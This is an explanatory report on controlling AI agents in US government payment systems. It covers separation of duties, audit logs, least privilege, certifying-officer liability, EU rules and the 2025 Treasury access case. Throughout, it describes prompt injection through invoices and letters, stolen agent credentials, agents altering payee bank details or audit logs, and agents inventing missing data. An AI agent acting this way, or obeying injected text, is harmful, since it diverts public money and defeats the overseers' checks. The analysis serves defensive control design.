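# Separation of duties and audit controls for AI agents in government payment and records systems

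## How a government payment is made, and where an AI agent could enter

Separation of duties, which auditors also call segregation of duties, means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it. Governments rely on it wherever public money leaves an account. One official prepares a payment, another approves it, a third releases the money, and somebody else later compares the books with the bank's records. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch a clerk's mistake. Governments also keep an audit log, a protected record of who did what in a system and when, so that an auditor can reconstruct a payment long afterward.

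An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that takes actions through software tools, such as querying a database or submitting a payment. Finance offices designed their controls for employees, who can be identified and can lose their careers, and for ordinary programs, which do the same thing every time. An agent differs from both. It can work through thousands of records in an hour, it can misread one in a way no clerk would, and text from an outsider can change what it does. There appears to be no public record so far of an agent that can change data in a central US payment system. Most of the evidence on how to control one therefore comes from human users and ordinary software, and using that evidence requires arguing that it also applies to agents.

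### One payment, from invoice to ledger

A company that has repaired a roof for a US federal agency might send its invoice through the Invoice Processing Platform, a Treasury service. The platform handled more than 1.02 million invoices worth $122.4 billion in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the capital investment plan of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the part of the Treasury that pays most of the government's bills. Staff at the agency that ordered the repair review and approve the invoice.

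The payment reaches the central systems only after that, when a data entry operator, an agency employee authorized to create and edit payment requests, builds a payment schedule in the Secure Payment System. A payment schedule is a batch of one or more payments that an agency submits and certifies together. The payments must all share a type and a method and go out at the same time, under the definition in *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General.

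A certifying officer then examines the schedule and approves it, confirming that the payment is legal, proper and correct and answering for it personally. The system separates duties in the simplest way, by giving the operator the job of writing the schedule and the certifying officer the job of approving it. This differs from the two-person rule, which requires two different authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect (security standards call this dual authorization). The roofer's payment does not meet that rule because one person writes the schedule and only one other approves it.

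The certified schedule gives the Treasury legal authority to pay. The Secure Payment System authenticates the certification and passes the schedule to the Payment Automation Manager, which validates it and processes more than a billion domestic payments a year. Eligible payments also go through two screens. Do Not Pay, a Treasury data service, looks for payees who should not receive the money, such as people who have died. The Treasury Offset Program compares names and taxpayer numbers with a database of people who owe the government money, and withholds what the law allows. If the roofing company has an old federal debt, it may receive less than it invoiced.

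A disbursing officer, the official who releases the money after certification, acts for the Treasury at this stage. The Payment Automation Manager submits payment files to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which moves the money, mostly by electronic transfer. The last link in the chain, as GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) sets it out, is the Central Accounting Reporting System, where the payment becomes an entry in the government's accounts. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.)

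Some payments take a different route. International payments go through a separate system, ITS.gov, and agencies with their own disbursing authority submit schedules and certifications directly to it, bypassing the Secure Payment System. Federal grants also have a separate route, the Automated Standard Application for Payments, in which the recipient starts the payment. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service reports that this system has more than 27,000 users and handles over $725 billion, about 13 percent of the bureau's payments by value. A recipient such as a university or state could use its own AI agent there before any federal office had adopted one.

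In fiscal year 2025 the bureau disbursed nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal entities. According to Treasury OIG, these payments totaled over $6 trillion and made up more than 88 percent of all federal payments that year. That is around 3.5 million payments a day, averaging roughly $4,600 each. Certifying officers approve payments in batches rather than reading each one, and software handles most of the line-by-line processing.

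Certification, validation and the debt screen are preventive controls, which stop a wrong action before it happens. The rest of that work consists of detective controls, which find a wrong action afterwards. For example, an accountant might reconcile the ledger with the bank's records and discover that the roofer was paid twice. The distinction matters more than usual for payments because the government may not be able to recover money it has sent.

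### Where an agent could act

An agent could enter this chain at six points: reading records, drafting a schedule, certifying it, changing payee data, administering the underlying database, and checking for fraud. The dangers described here are inferences from what each kind of access permits. Records of what people did with the same access are useful where they exist, but they are not direct evidence of what an agent would do.

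Three problems recur with AI agents. The agent can make a mistake. An outsider can make it follow their instructions by placing text in material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or a thief can steal the agent's credentials, the password or digital key it uses to log in, and act in its name.

Read access lets a user or program see data, and write access lets it create, change or delete data. An agent with only read access cannot redirect a payment, but it can still tell an official that the roofer's invoice is unpaid when the money went out last week, and the official may then pay again. A hidden line in an invoice could also induce the agent to copy other suppliers' bank details into a reply. Anyone who steals the agent's key can see whatever the agent could see, which is the reason for least privilege, the practice of giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for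 only as long as it needs it. For example, an agent that answers questions about one agency's invoices does not need access to another agency's payroll.

Finance offices will probably want to hand over the drafting of payment schedules first, since it is tedious and someone else has to sign. Errors already occur when people do this work. Treasury OIG found that ITS.gov had issued duplicate payment schedules because nothing stopped agencies with their own disbursing authority from using the same schedule number twice. Treasury management answered that the paying agency should have checked the payment before certifying it. Both points seem right, and both apply to an agent. Software that resubmits a schedule when it gets no reply would create the same problem, and could repeat it many times within hours.

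The inspector general recommended a control that refuses a repeated schedule number within the same fiscal year. This is a small example of a policy gate, ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. Because the gate does not depend on the agent's judgement or good behaviour, it would stop a repeated number whether it came from a confused agent, a poisoned invoice or a thief. It would not stop a new schedule with a false payee. But a thief who holds only the drafting agent's key would still need a certifying officer to certify that schedule, so the outcome depends on how carefully the officer checks it.

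If an AI agent takes over the certifying officer's role, that protection is lost. The steps after certification check whether the schedule is valid, whether the certification is authentic, and whether the payee owes a debt or has died. None of them checks whether the roof was repaired, so no later step before payment would catch a certifying agent's mistake about this. An invoice with hidden instructions might also manipulate the certifying agent just as it did the agent that drafted the schedule, in which case separating the two roles would not stop the attack. A thief with credentials to both draft and certify would control the whole payment. One partial remedy is a single-use approval, which is tied to one exact action, expires, and cannot be reused. A thief who captured an approval to pay the roofing company $40,000 could use it only for that payment, and only once.

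Of all the steps in a payment, changing payee data may be the most attractive target for fraud. If somebody alters the account number on file for the roofing company, the next invoice is genuine, the amount is correct, and the certifying officer sees a familiar name, but the money goes to someone else. An agent could cause this without any attacker by merging the records of two companies with similar names. It could also act on a fraudulent letter announcing that the company has changed banks. Clerks can fall for such letters too, but a letter to an agent can contain instructions to the agent as well as false information, and an agent with write access to the whole supplier file could apply the change to every record it touches.

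The later checks offer limited help here. Treasury OIG found that the Payment Automation Manager had no control to reject payments with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers. The debt screen matches on name and number, so an invalid number weakens that screen too. Agencies' human staff and existing software produced those entries, and there is no obvious reason why an agent's entries would fare differently. An agent asked to complete a form with a missing number may also invent a plausible one.

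The application separates the operator from the certifying officer through the screens and permissions each uses. An administrator with write access to the underlying database may be able to change a payment schedule, or the record of its approval, without holding either role, unless authentication of the certification detects the change. An AI agent with the same access might run a clean-up on the live system that it meant to run on a test copy. It would also read error messages and support tickets, and outsiders can sometimes influence what those contain. Someone who stole the agent's key might tamper with the audit log first, if the key gave access to it.

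Such access can be granted by mistake, as it was in early 2025, when the bureau gave a Treasury employee write access to the Secure Payment System's database. The bureau removed the access the next day, and there was no sign that the employee had used it. Comparing records across systems can reveal tampering, but the inspector general noted discrepancies between the Secure Payment System's records and the Payment Automation Manager's. Anyone looking for one altered schedule would have to distinguish it from these existing discrepancies.

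The remaining step, fraud checking, suits an agent best because the agent can recommend a hold without being able to pay anyone. It could still let through a payment to a dead person or stop a living pensioner's benefit. In fiscal year 2025 the Treasury's death screening processed 186,985 payments totalling $1.4 billion, or about $7,500 each, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. If an agent wrongly held one in a hundred of those, it would delay about 1,870 payments to people or organisations. Prompt injection would come from applicants, who write much of what a fraud checker reads and have a strong motive to mislead it. A thief with stolen credentials could clear fraud flags or learn which payments trigger them.

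### What governments use AI for now

The Treasury has used AI around payments for some years, mostly statistical models that score transactions. Government Executive (2024) reported that the department prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal year 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. The department credited $1 billion of recoveries to machine learning that catches check fraud. These models do not choose a next step or use tools, so they are not agents, and their results are not evidence of how agents would perform.

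This screening has grown quickly. In GovCIO Media's *Treasury Expands Data Analytics to Combat Fraud, Improper Payments*, Justin Marsico, an executive at the bureau, described the change as a move from agencies protecting their own funds to one service for the whole government. In an October 2026 release carried by Newsroom America, the Treasury announced that the share of federal programs with access to Do Not Pay had risen from 4 to 99 percent within the fiscal year, with 2.3 billion records screened. The summary of the release does not mention AI, and much of the work is simply matching one list against another.

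The best guide to AI use in general is the inventory that federal agencies must publish every year. The Treasury's list for 2025 has 129 uses, up from 54, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accounts for 61 of them, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. Tools in operation at the IRS answer employees' questions, process one type of tax form, handle help-desk tickets and flag possible fraud for a human to review. Many others are chatbots for taxpayers, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites 32 chatbot entries in a GAO spreadsheet of IRS uses. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the Treasury, also includes robotic process automation, in which a program carries out routine steps by fixed rules.

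Two of the IRS entries are agentic tools, and both were still in pre-deployment when FedScoop described them. One would check the code that configures the agency's cloud systems for security and compliance faults, and make "bounded decisions" (the inventory's term) under human oversight. The other would route taxpayers' mail after scanning. Neither would make payments, but the mail router still deserves attention because all its input is text from outsiders and a misrouted letter can delay a refund.

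Under a Treasury Department privacy assessment (2026), employees may also use a general chatbot, ChatGPT Enterprise, to summarise and analyse all but the most sensitive data. The assessment classes it as a support tool, not a system of record. In practice, the AI is used at the reading stage, and a person takes the results to the next step.

Plans are vaguer, and official documents do not always distinguish them from current practice. *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) puts "current and planned" uses in a single list, so the list does not show that any of them is in use. Its statement that AI "can streamline administrative processes and optimize HR and finance functions" is too general to identify a specific use in finance. The bureau's commissioner, Tim Gribben, named AI among seven priorities for 2026, without giving details, in slides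 for the AGA DC Chapter's *Leading in Times of Extreme Change* (2026), a training event for government accountants. In the bureau's capital plan, the entries for domestic payments, international payments and central accounting cover moves to the cloud, new payment formats and old equipment, but include no AI agents.

Governor Christopher Waller said in February 2026 that the Federal Reserve, which moves the money, was building AI into its payments work and the financial services it provides to the Treasury, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Powers Internal Operations With New General-Purpose AI* (2026). This puts AI near the last step of the payment process, but it does not mean that an agent can send a payment.

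States and cities may get there sooner. PYMNTS's *Urban Institute Urges Guardrails as Governments Experiment With Agentic AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 they were beginning to experiment with systems that act on their own. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) reported that agents were taking on permits, document validation and benefits claims, which lead to payments once approved.

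The inspector general's audit, the bureau's plans and the reporting on the Treasury's inventory show no AI agent with write access to a central federal payment system. This is moderately good evidence about the Treasury's own systems, but weaker evidence about systems further removed from them. The records are American, so they do not show what finance ministries in other countries have connected to their payment systems.

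In the United States, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and nearly 60 percent of those with a known status were in pilot or pre-deployment, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies compile the lists themselves, and the lists leave out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. They also leave out the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, even though that department is one of those that keep their own disbursing authority.

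Public reporting can also give little detail about AI in purchased software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lets agencies report many uses of commercial off-the-shelf AI together rather than one by one. If a supplier of accounting software turns on an agent inside its product, the public record might be a line confirming that the agency uses that type of product.

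An agent that did appear might also not be classified as "high-impact." Agencies must apply minimum risk practices to high-impact uses, which make up about 12 percent of the total. A use qualifies only if AI is the principal basis for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called that definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. It could arguably exclude an agent that drafts every payment schedule in a department for a certifying officer who approves them by the hundred.

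## What the law and the control standards require

OMB's test for high-impact AI is the US rule most plainly aimed at AI, but other rules probably matter more for a payment agent. Congress, OMB, GAO and NIST have set rules for anyone who handles public money or uses a federal computer system, and these apply whether or not an agent counts as high-impact. Most were written with employees and ordinary programs in mind, so an agency has to check whether each rule's wording requires a human. Where it does not, the agency must decide whether the agent is a user, an employee's tool, or the holder of a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program.

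### The financial integrity act and its two interpreters

The broadest rules come from the Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982, which requires executive agencies to have controls that reasonably ensure that spending is lawful, assets are safe from waste and theft, and accounts are accurate. Each year, the head of each agency must tell the President and Congress either that the controls are adequate or what is wrong with them and when the agency will fix it. These duties apply whether a clerk or an AI agent makes a payment. If an AI agent pays a contractor twice, the agency must find and correct the weakness that allowed it.

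Congress left the details to GAO and OMB, which now disagree about GAO's authority over executive agencies. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, issues standards for internal control, known as the Green Book. OMB issues guidelines for evaluating controls in Circular A-123. According to GAO's *The Green Book*, the act requires executive agencies to follow GAO's standards. But when OMB (2026) reissued the circular on March 10, its director wrote that earlier versions had "overly deferred" to outside bodies such as GAO, and that the views of those bodies do not bind the executive branch.

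For most purposes the disagreement changes little, because OMB kept the five components and 17 principles that GAO uses. It could matter to an agency that is about to install an AI agent. The current Green Book, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), has applied since the start of fiscal year 2026. It requires agencies to have a documented process for assessing significant changes and to finish the assessment before making a change. OMB only encourages agencies to use such a process. An agency could arguably connect an AI agent to its payment software before studying the risks without breaching OMB's circular, though an auditor working from the Green Book would object.

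The circular defines separation of duties as dividing key tasks "among various employees and units of an organization". An agent is not an employee, and it is probably not a unit either. OMB also tells agencies that a control should not cost more than the loss it is meant to prevent. A second human approval is easier to justify under this rule when an agent drafts the payments. The approval costs about the same whoever drafted the payment, but the potential loss is larger because an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand payments before anybody looks.

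### Segregation of duties in the Green Book

Under GAO's Green Book, management divides key duties "among different people" so that no individual controls all key aspects of a transaction. The duties to separate are authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling any related assets.

Suppose an agency has one agent draft payments and a second agent approve them, each with its own account and role. This arrangement fails a literal reading of separation of duties, because the agency has not divided the work among people. A more generous reading attributes each agent's work to the employee who directs it. The arrangement then passes if different employees answer for the two agents and neither can instruct the other's agent, but it fails if one administrator runs both. The generous reading seems more useful because it depends on who can change the software,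 which auditors already ask about ordinary programs. It also fits GAO's text on information technology, where segregation of duties is supposed to stop individuals from controlling all critical stages of a process or overriding automated ones.

The section of the U.S. Code headed *Audits by agencies* prohibits a disbursing official from auditing vouchers (formal requests for payment) for which that official is responsible. An AI agent that helped release payments and later audited them would defeat the purpose of this rule without violating its wording, because an agent is not an official.

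GAO's Green Book describes automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. That generalisation is fair for fixed programs but not for agents, whose errors are irregular. An agency that lists an agent's review among its automated controls therefore claims a reliability that GAO attributed to a different kind of software.

The Green Book mentions AI in its text on acquiring and developing systems, where it groups AI software with search engines and outside service providers. It says managers should evaluate the risks to the completeness, accuracy and validity of the information they send to the software and get back. This suits a chatbot that answers questions, but not an agent with write access, which can change a payee's bank account without giving anyone an answer to evaluate. GAO's text on authorisation is stricter, and limits both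 authorising and executing a transaction to "persons acting within the scope of their authority".

Some offices, such as a commission with a single finance clerk, are too small to have one person enter a payment and another review it. Where segregation of duties is not practical "because of limited personnel or other factors", GAO directs management to design alternative controls against fraud, waste and abuse, but does not specify which ones. For instance, the head of the commission might read the bank statement every month, or another agency's finance office might compare each payment with the contract.

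An agent with read-only access could help such an office by comparing every payment with its contract and reporting mismatches to the head of the commission, a check the office never had. But an agency could also use the exception as an excuse, by cutting its finance staff, giving an agent the whole process, and then pointing to its limited personnel. The phrase "other factors" leaves too much room for that argument. However, GAO wants managers to consider preventive controls first, and treats the inability to use one as a rare situation that calls for stronger and faster detective controls, so an agency that created its own staff shortage by installing an agent is a poor candidate for the exception.

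### The security controls

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 adds a layer for computer systems. It requires agencies to protect their information and systems in proportion to the harm a failure could do, and it covers systems that contractors run for them, so an agency cannot escape it by renting an agent from a vendor. Agencies must also follow minimum security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These lead to Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact and starts from the matching baseline, a preselected list of controls. (This rating concerns the system and is separate from OMB's category of high-impact AI.)

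The NIST catalogue applies to agents more easily than the Green Book does. NIST defines a user as an individual or a process acting on behalf of an individual, and its account types include system and service accounts. An agent that drafts text for a clerk to enter is a tool with no account of its own, and the system's records show only the clerk. An agent that works inside the clerk's session is a process acting on the clerk's behalf. It inherits all of the clerk's access, which is usually more than it needs, and the payment system may be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's. An agent that runs unattended overnight needs a service account, and an employee should be responsible for that account.

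Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an agency to identify which duties of individuals need separating and set access rights to match. NIST's commentary refers to individuals or roles, and adds that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service applies a similar rule to the Secure Payment System. Nobody may be both data entry operator and certifying officer for the same agency location code, which identifies the paying office. Software can enforce this by comparing two user identities, but this would not detect a single AI agent acting for both users. To detect that, an agency would have to record which agent acts for which employee and treat a shared agent as a conflict.

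AC-6, on least privilege, is the easiest of these controls to apply to an agent because it covers "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)". It ties access to the assigned task, which is hard to define for an agent. A payroll clerk's duties stay much the same from year to year, while an agent's task may be a one-sentence instruction written the same day. An agency that sets access for the widest task the agent might ever receive complies with the control's wording but gets little protection.

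AC-3(2), dual authorization, is the two-person rule. NIST lets each agency choose which actions need it and does not include it in any of the three baselines, though AC-5 and AC-6 are in the moderate and high baselines. An agency can therefore run a high-impact payment system without a two-person rule. The control requires two individuals, so approval by a person and an agent would not satisfy it. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotating copies of the same model would not help much, because a misleading invoice that gets past one copy could get past the others.

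The AU family covers audit and accountability. AU-2 requires the agency to decide which events to log, and AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and which individuals or other entities were involved. AU-6 requires somebody to review the records. AU-9 protects them from tampering, with an optional enhancement that requires two people to approve deleting or moving them. AU-10, which is only in the high baseline, requires evidence that a particular individual, or a process acting for one, took a particular action. A log line showing that a service account changed the roofer's bank details could meet AU-3. But an investigator could not learn from it whose instruction the agent was following or which letter it had read, so an agency that wants to explain an agent's actions has to record more than the minimum.

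NIST planned to adapt the catalogue through control overlays. Its August 2025 *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance made by tailoring a baseline, and proposes overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems, among other uses. The October 2026 version of the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. The only overlay text there is a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI, such as models that score transactions for fraud.

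The page's title comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". An official looking for the agent overlays now has to search for "SI agents". Until NIST publishes the overlays, agencies have to tailor the general catalogue themselves, and auditors have no agreed set of agent controls to test against. NIST is working separately on how agents should identify themselves to other systems.

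### Whether an agent may certify a payment

An AI agent cannot certify a payment voucher because it is not an agency head, officer or employee. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Vouchers*, a disbursing official may pay out money only on a voucher certified by the head of the agency or by "an officer or employee" with the head's written authorization.

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Certifying Officer Training* requires a certifying officer to be a government employee who has passed an exam, which rules out an AI agent. A contractor may serve as a data entry operator but may not certify. Treasury's *Requirements For Scheduling Payments Disbursed By The Bureau Of The Fiscal Service* has agencies designate "individuals" as certifying officers and data entry operators, so an agent apparently cannot be an operator in its own name either. It could still prepare the data that an operator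 submits, as accounting software already does.

The certifying officer must be an employee because the role carries personal liability. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, the officer is responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. If a payment is illegal, or is wrong because the certificate was inaccurate, the officer must repay it. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Job Aid 2* explains that this liability is automatic and that the officer must petition for relief afterward. If the officer does not get relief, the government can take the money from the officer's pay, according to the Financial Management Service's *Now That You're a Certifying Officer* (2007), a handbook from the bureau's predecessor. An officer who does the job badly can also be demoted or dismissed,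 but none of these sanctions would affect an agent.

The statute offers two main grounds for relief. One is that the officer relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The other is that the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it.

If an agent drafted the roofer's $40,000 payment and summarised the file for the certifying officer, who approved it, and the roof was never repaired, the officer would owe $40,000. The second ground would fail because the government never got the repair. The first would depend on what the officer looked at. An inspection report is an official record, but an agent's summary of it probably is not. If the report recorded that the work was unfinished, and the officer could have opened it, the officer would find it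 hard to argue that reasonable inquiry could not have revealed the problem.

In 2007, GAO considered an officer who had certified a purchase card bill that included improper transactions, and concluded that liability attached to certifying the bill. An officer who certifies 500 payments in bulk on an AI agent's recommendation is therefore liable for all 500.

Even before AI, certifying officers could not check everything. In 2007, the Financial Management Service counted nearly 1,600 of them, together accountable for more than $1.7 trillion a year, an average of over $1 billion each. According to its handbook, officers often cannot review the source documents and must rely on payment systems and the people who run them. The practical issue is therefore when an officer can reasonably rely on a system.

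GAO (2002) addressed this in a decision on the Transportation Security Administration's proposed time and attendance system. Airport screeners would swipe a card at the start and end of each shift, and software would round the times within a seven-minute grace period. A supervisor would approve the hours, and a more senior official would then pass on the records for a whole airport, possibly 1,000 at a time. Four certifying officers asked whether they could get relief if they relied on this system and a payment was wrong.

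GAO replied that the technology in a payment system does not alter the basic concepts of accountability, but that it considers whether the officer's reliance on the system was reasonable when deciding on relief. It looks for documentation from the agency showing that the system works effectively and produces accurate information. GAO concluded that the senior official did not need first-hand knowledge of anyone's hours, because the supervisors had it, and that the rounding was acceptable because the agency would keep the original times and a trail of all changes. It also told the agency to test the system, especially in its first year, and to give the certifying officers assurances about the results. GAO had not audited the system, and it did not promise relief in advance.

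By analogy, an officer could reasonably rely on an agent in some circumstances, but the comparison has two weak points. GAO accepted the airport system because the hours were first approved by a supervisor who saw the screeners at work. If an agent took over that approval, nobody in the process would have first-hand knowledge of the hours, and the agency would have to check them against some other source. Testing is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a time clock, which rounds the same way every month, because an agent can handle two similar invoices differently and its behaviour may change when the vendor updates the model. To support an officer's claim for relief, an agency would probably need measured error rates for the version in use and new tests after each update. GAO has not set such a standard for agents, so this is an inference from what it asked of ordinary software.

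It is also unclear who can relieve the officer of liability. The statute gives that power to the Comptroller General, but in 1991 the Justice Department concluded that the Comptroller General, as part of the legislative branch, could not constitutionally relieve executive officials. The Financial Management Service therefore told officers that GAO's decisions do not relieve them and that each agency assesses its own officers' liability. Yet the Treasury's current job aid still quotes the statute, including its reference to the Comptroller General. The safer course for an officer who is uneasy about an agent is to ask for an advance decision before certifying, as the four officers did in 2002.

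The law plainly rules out appointing an AI agent as a certifying officer, so an agency is unlikely to do it. A more likely failure is that an officer lets an agent use the officer's login, or approves whatever it recommends. The signature is then genuine and the officer is liable, but no employee has examined the payment. Under the Treasury's financial manual, the certifying officer, not the disbursing officer, is responsible for ensuring that certified payments are not improper, so the official who releases the money has no duty to make up for the missing review.

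### Advice and rules written for AI

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) is the most detailed official advice on agents, though it is non-binding. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1, 2026, as joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests that an organisation consider whether it could simplify or abolish a repetitive process before automating it.

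Taken literally, this would keep agents away from most of a central payment system. But the agencies also set out how to control riskier work, evidently because they expected some readers to go further. They say a human should approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend checkpoints where an error would do serious harm, and give system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. Payments are not among these examples, but the guidance also stresses human review for actions that are hard to reverse, which surely include sending money to a stranger's bank account. Drafting a payment for a person to review is easier to defend as low-risk.

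The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners allows several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, but asks for human approval as well as agreement among the agents when the stakes are high. Approval by agents alone is questionable for payments, because one invoice could easily mislead them all. The other recommendations are sounder, and go beyond the general catalogue by treating agents as distinct actors. The guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and be unable to change its own privileges, and that agents that read have separate roles from agents that act. It also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

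Two of the guidance's scenarios concern payments. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. In the other, several agents approve payments or update records together, something goes wrong, and nobody can establish which agent caused it. The agencies present both scenarios as illustrations rather than incidents, so they are evidence of what security specialists worry about, not of how often such failures happen.

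OMB's rules on AI bind agencies but are much less specific about payments. The main one, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), requires minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. These would be useful for an agent that decides benefit claims, but they may not apply to one that only drafts payments. Each agency also has a chief AI officer, who may have to refuse an AI agent access to the payment system. MeriTalk reported that the memo recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", a role that fits poorly with refusing access.

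A companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI. A third, M-26-04 of December 2025, sets principles against bias and has agencies ask vendors for documentation of their models, including their training and risk mitigation. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The White House list of OMB memoranda up to June 2026 also includes a May memo on agency logging, M-26-14. None of the titles on that list mentions AI agents. An agency that wants to know whether an AI agent may change a supplier's bank details has to work out the answer from the older rules.

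### The European Union

The EU divides payment duties in a similar way but attaches different consequences to mistakes. Its Financial Regulation, which governs the EU institutions' own budget, assigns spending decisions to an authorising officer, and payments and accounts to an accounting officer. No one may hold both positions. Before the authorising officer approves an operation, it must be verified by someone who is neither the person who initiated it nor that person's subordinate. The US rules described above don't exclude subordinates in this way. Such a rule would be useful for AI agents, because an agent that checks payments should not take instructions from the official or agent whose payments it checks.

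Like the US rules, the regulation assumes that human staff fill these roles. Its liability rules are milder, because an EU official generally has to compensate the institution only for serious misconduct, while a US certifying officer is automatically liable and must then seek relief. Member states have their own systems for national spending. France, which has long separated the official who orders a payment from the accountant who makes it, held its public accountants personally liable for wrong payments until 2023, when it switched to penalties for serious fault. Under a fault-based system, an official who relied on an agent would mainly have to show that doing so was not reckless. This is easier than meeting the US test, so the official has less reason to open the inspection report.

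The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agent that pays roofing companies is not on the high-risk list. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An agent that assembles a benefits file for a human decision-maker might therefore be exempt, and it might also fall outside OMB's definition in the United States.

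Where the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider must build the system to record events automatically, and the authority using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The authority must also assign human oversight to competent people. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification systems, not for payments.

The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind agents run on, followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties, including logging, were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits. A benefits office therefore needs to check the amended text before relying on either date, though it would be unwise to run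 a benefits agent without logs in the meantime.

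## Granting, limiting and removing access

Most of these rules depend on someone setting permissions correctly and keeping them correct. An access right goes through six steps. Someone requests it for a particular user, and a manager who knows the work approves it. An administrator grants it by changing what the user's account can do, and someone checks that the change matches the approval. Managers review the right periodically, and an administrator removes it when the user leaves or no longer needs it.

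Each step can fail even when the others are done correctly. If a manager approves read access for a payroll clerk but the administrator grants write access by mistake, the approval record is correct but the clerk can change salaries. An AI agent's access should go through the same steps, but the events that prompt them for an employee, such as being hired or leaving, may never happen for an agent.

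The audits described here all concern human users. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed public comments to NIST on agent security and found wide agreement that basic security principles still matter for agents but need adapting. This agreement reflects expert opinion rather than testing, but it supports using the failures found in audits of human users as a guide to what agents need.

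### The 2025 Treasury case

Two Treasury employees gained access to the central payment systems in early 2025, and several steps in the process went wrong. An executive order of January 20, 2025 told agencies to set up teams for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). At the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury's team was to study how payments move through the systems and to identify foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. GAO audited the team's access and refers to the two employees as employee A and employee B.

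Employee A, a senior adviser, never had an account on the payment systems but could ask bureau staff to open any of them and show A particular data. Officials called this "over the shoulder" access. It left no log tied to A, so the bureau could not give GAO a complete list of the systems A had seen. A did not reply to GAO's questions. When GAO published its report in April 2026, it was still trying to establish what A had viewed.

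Employee B had a bureau laptop and direct access. The Treasury classed B's position as "special-sensitive", its term for jobs whose holders could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked B's fingerprints, reviewed a security questionnaire, and granted an interim secret clearance on January 22, before the full background investigation. Bureau policy did not specify how much of an investigation must be complete before someone can see all the data in the payment systems, so GAO could not tell whether B's screening was sufficient.

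B had not signed the bureau's rules of behavior, the security rules that every user must accept before getting access. Officials assumed that B had signed because bureau employees normally have to sign before they receive a laptop. But B worked for the Treasury's central office, and Treasury OIG found that B had not gone through the bureau's usual onboarding. When officials noticed this, they asked B to sign, but B resigned the same day.

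B never completed the security training either. Policy required basic training within five days of getting access to bureau systems. Officials pointed to a different deadline, 60 days after getting a computer, and B left the Treasury after 16 days. Officials told GAO that they had briefed B in person, but they could show only that a meeting took place, not what it covered.

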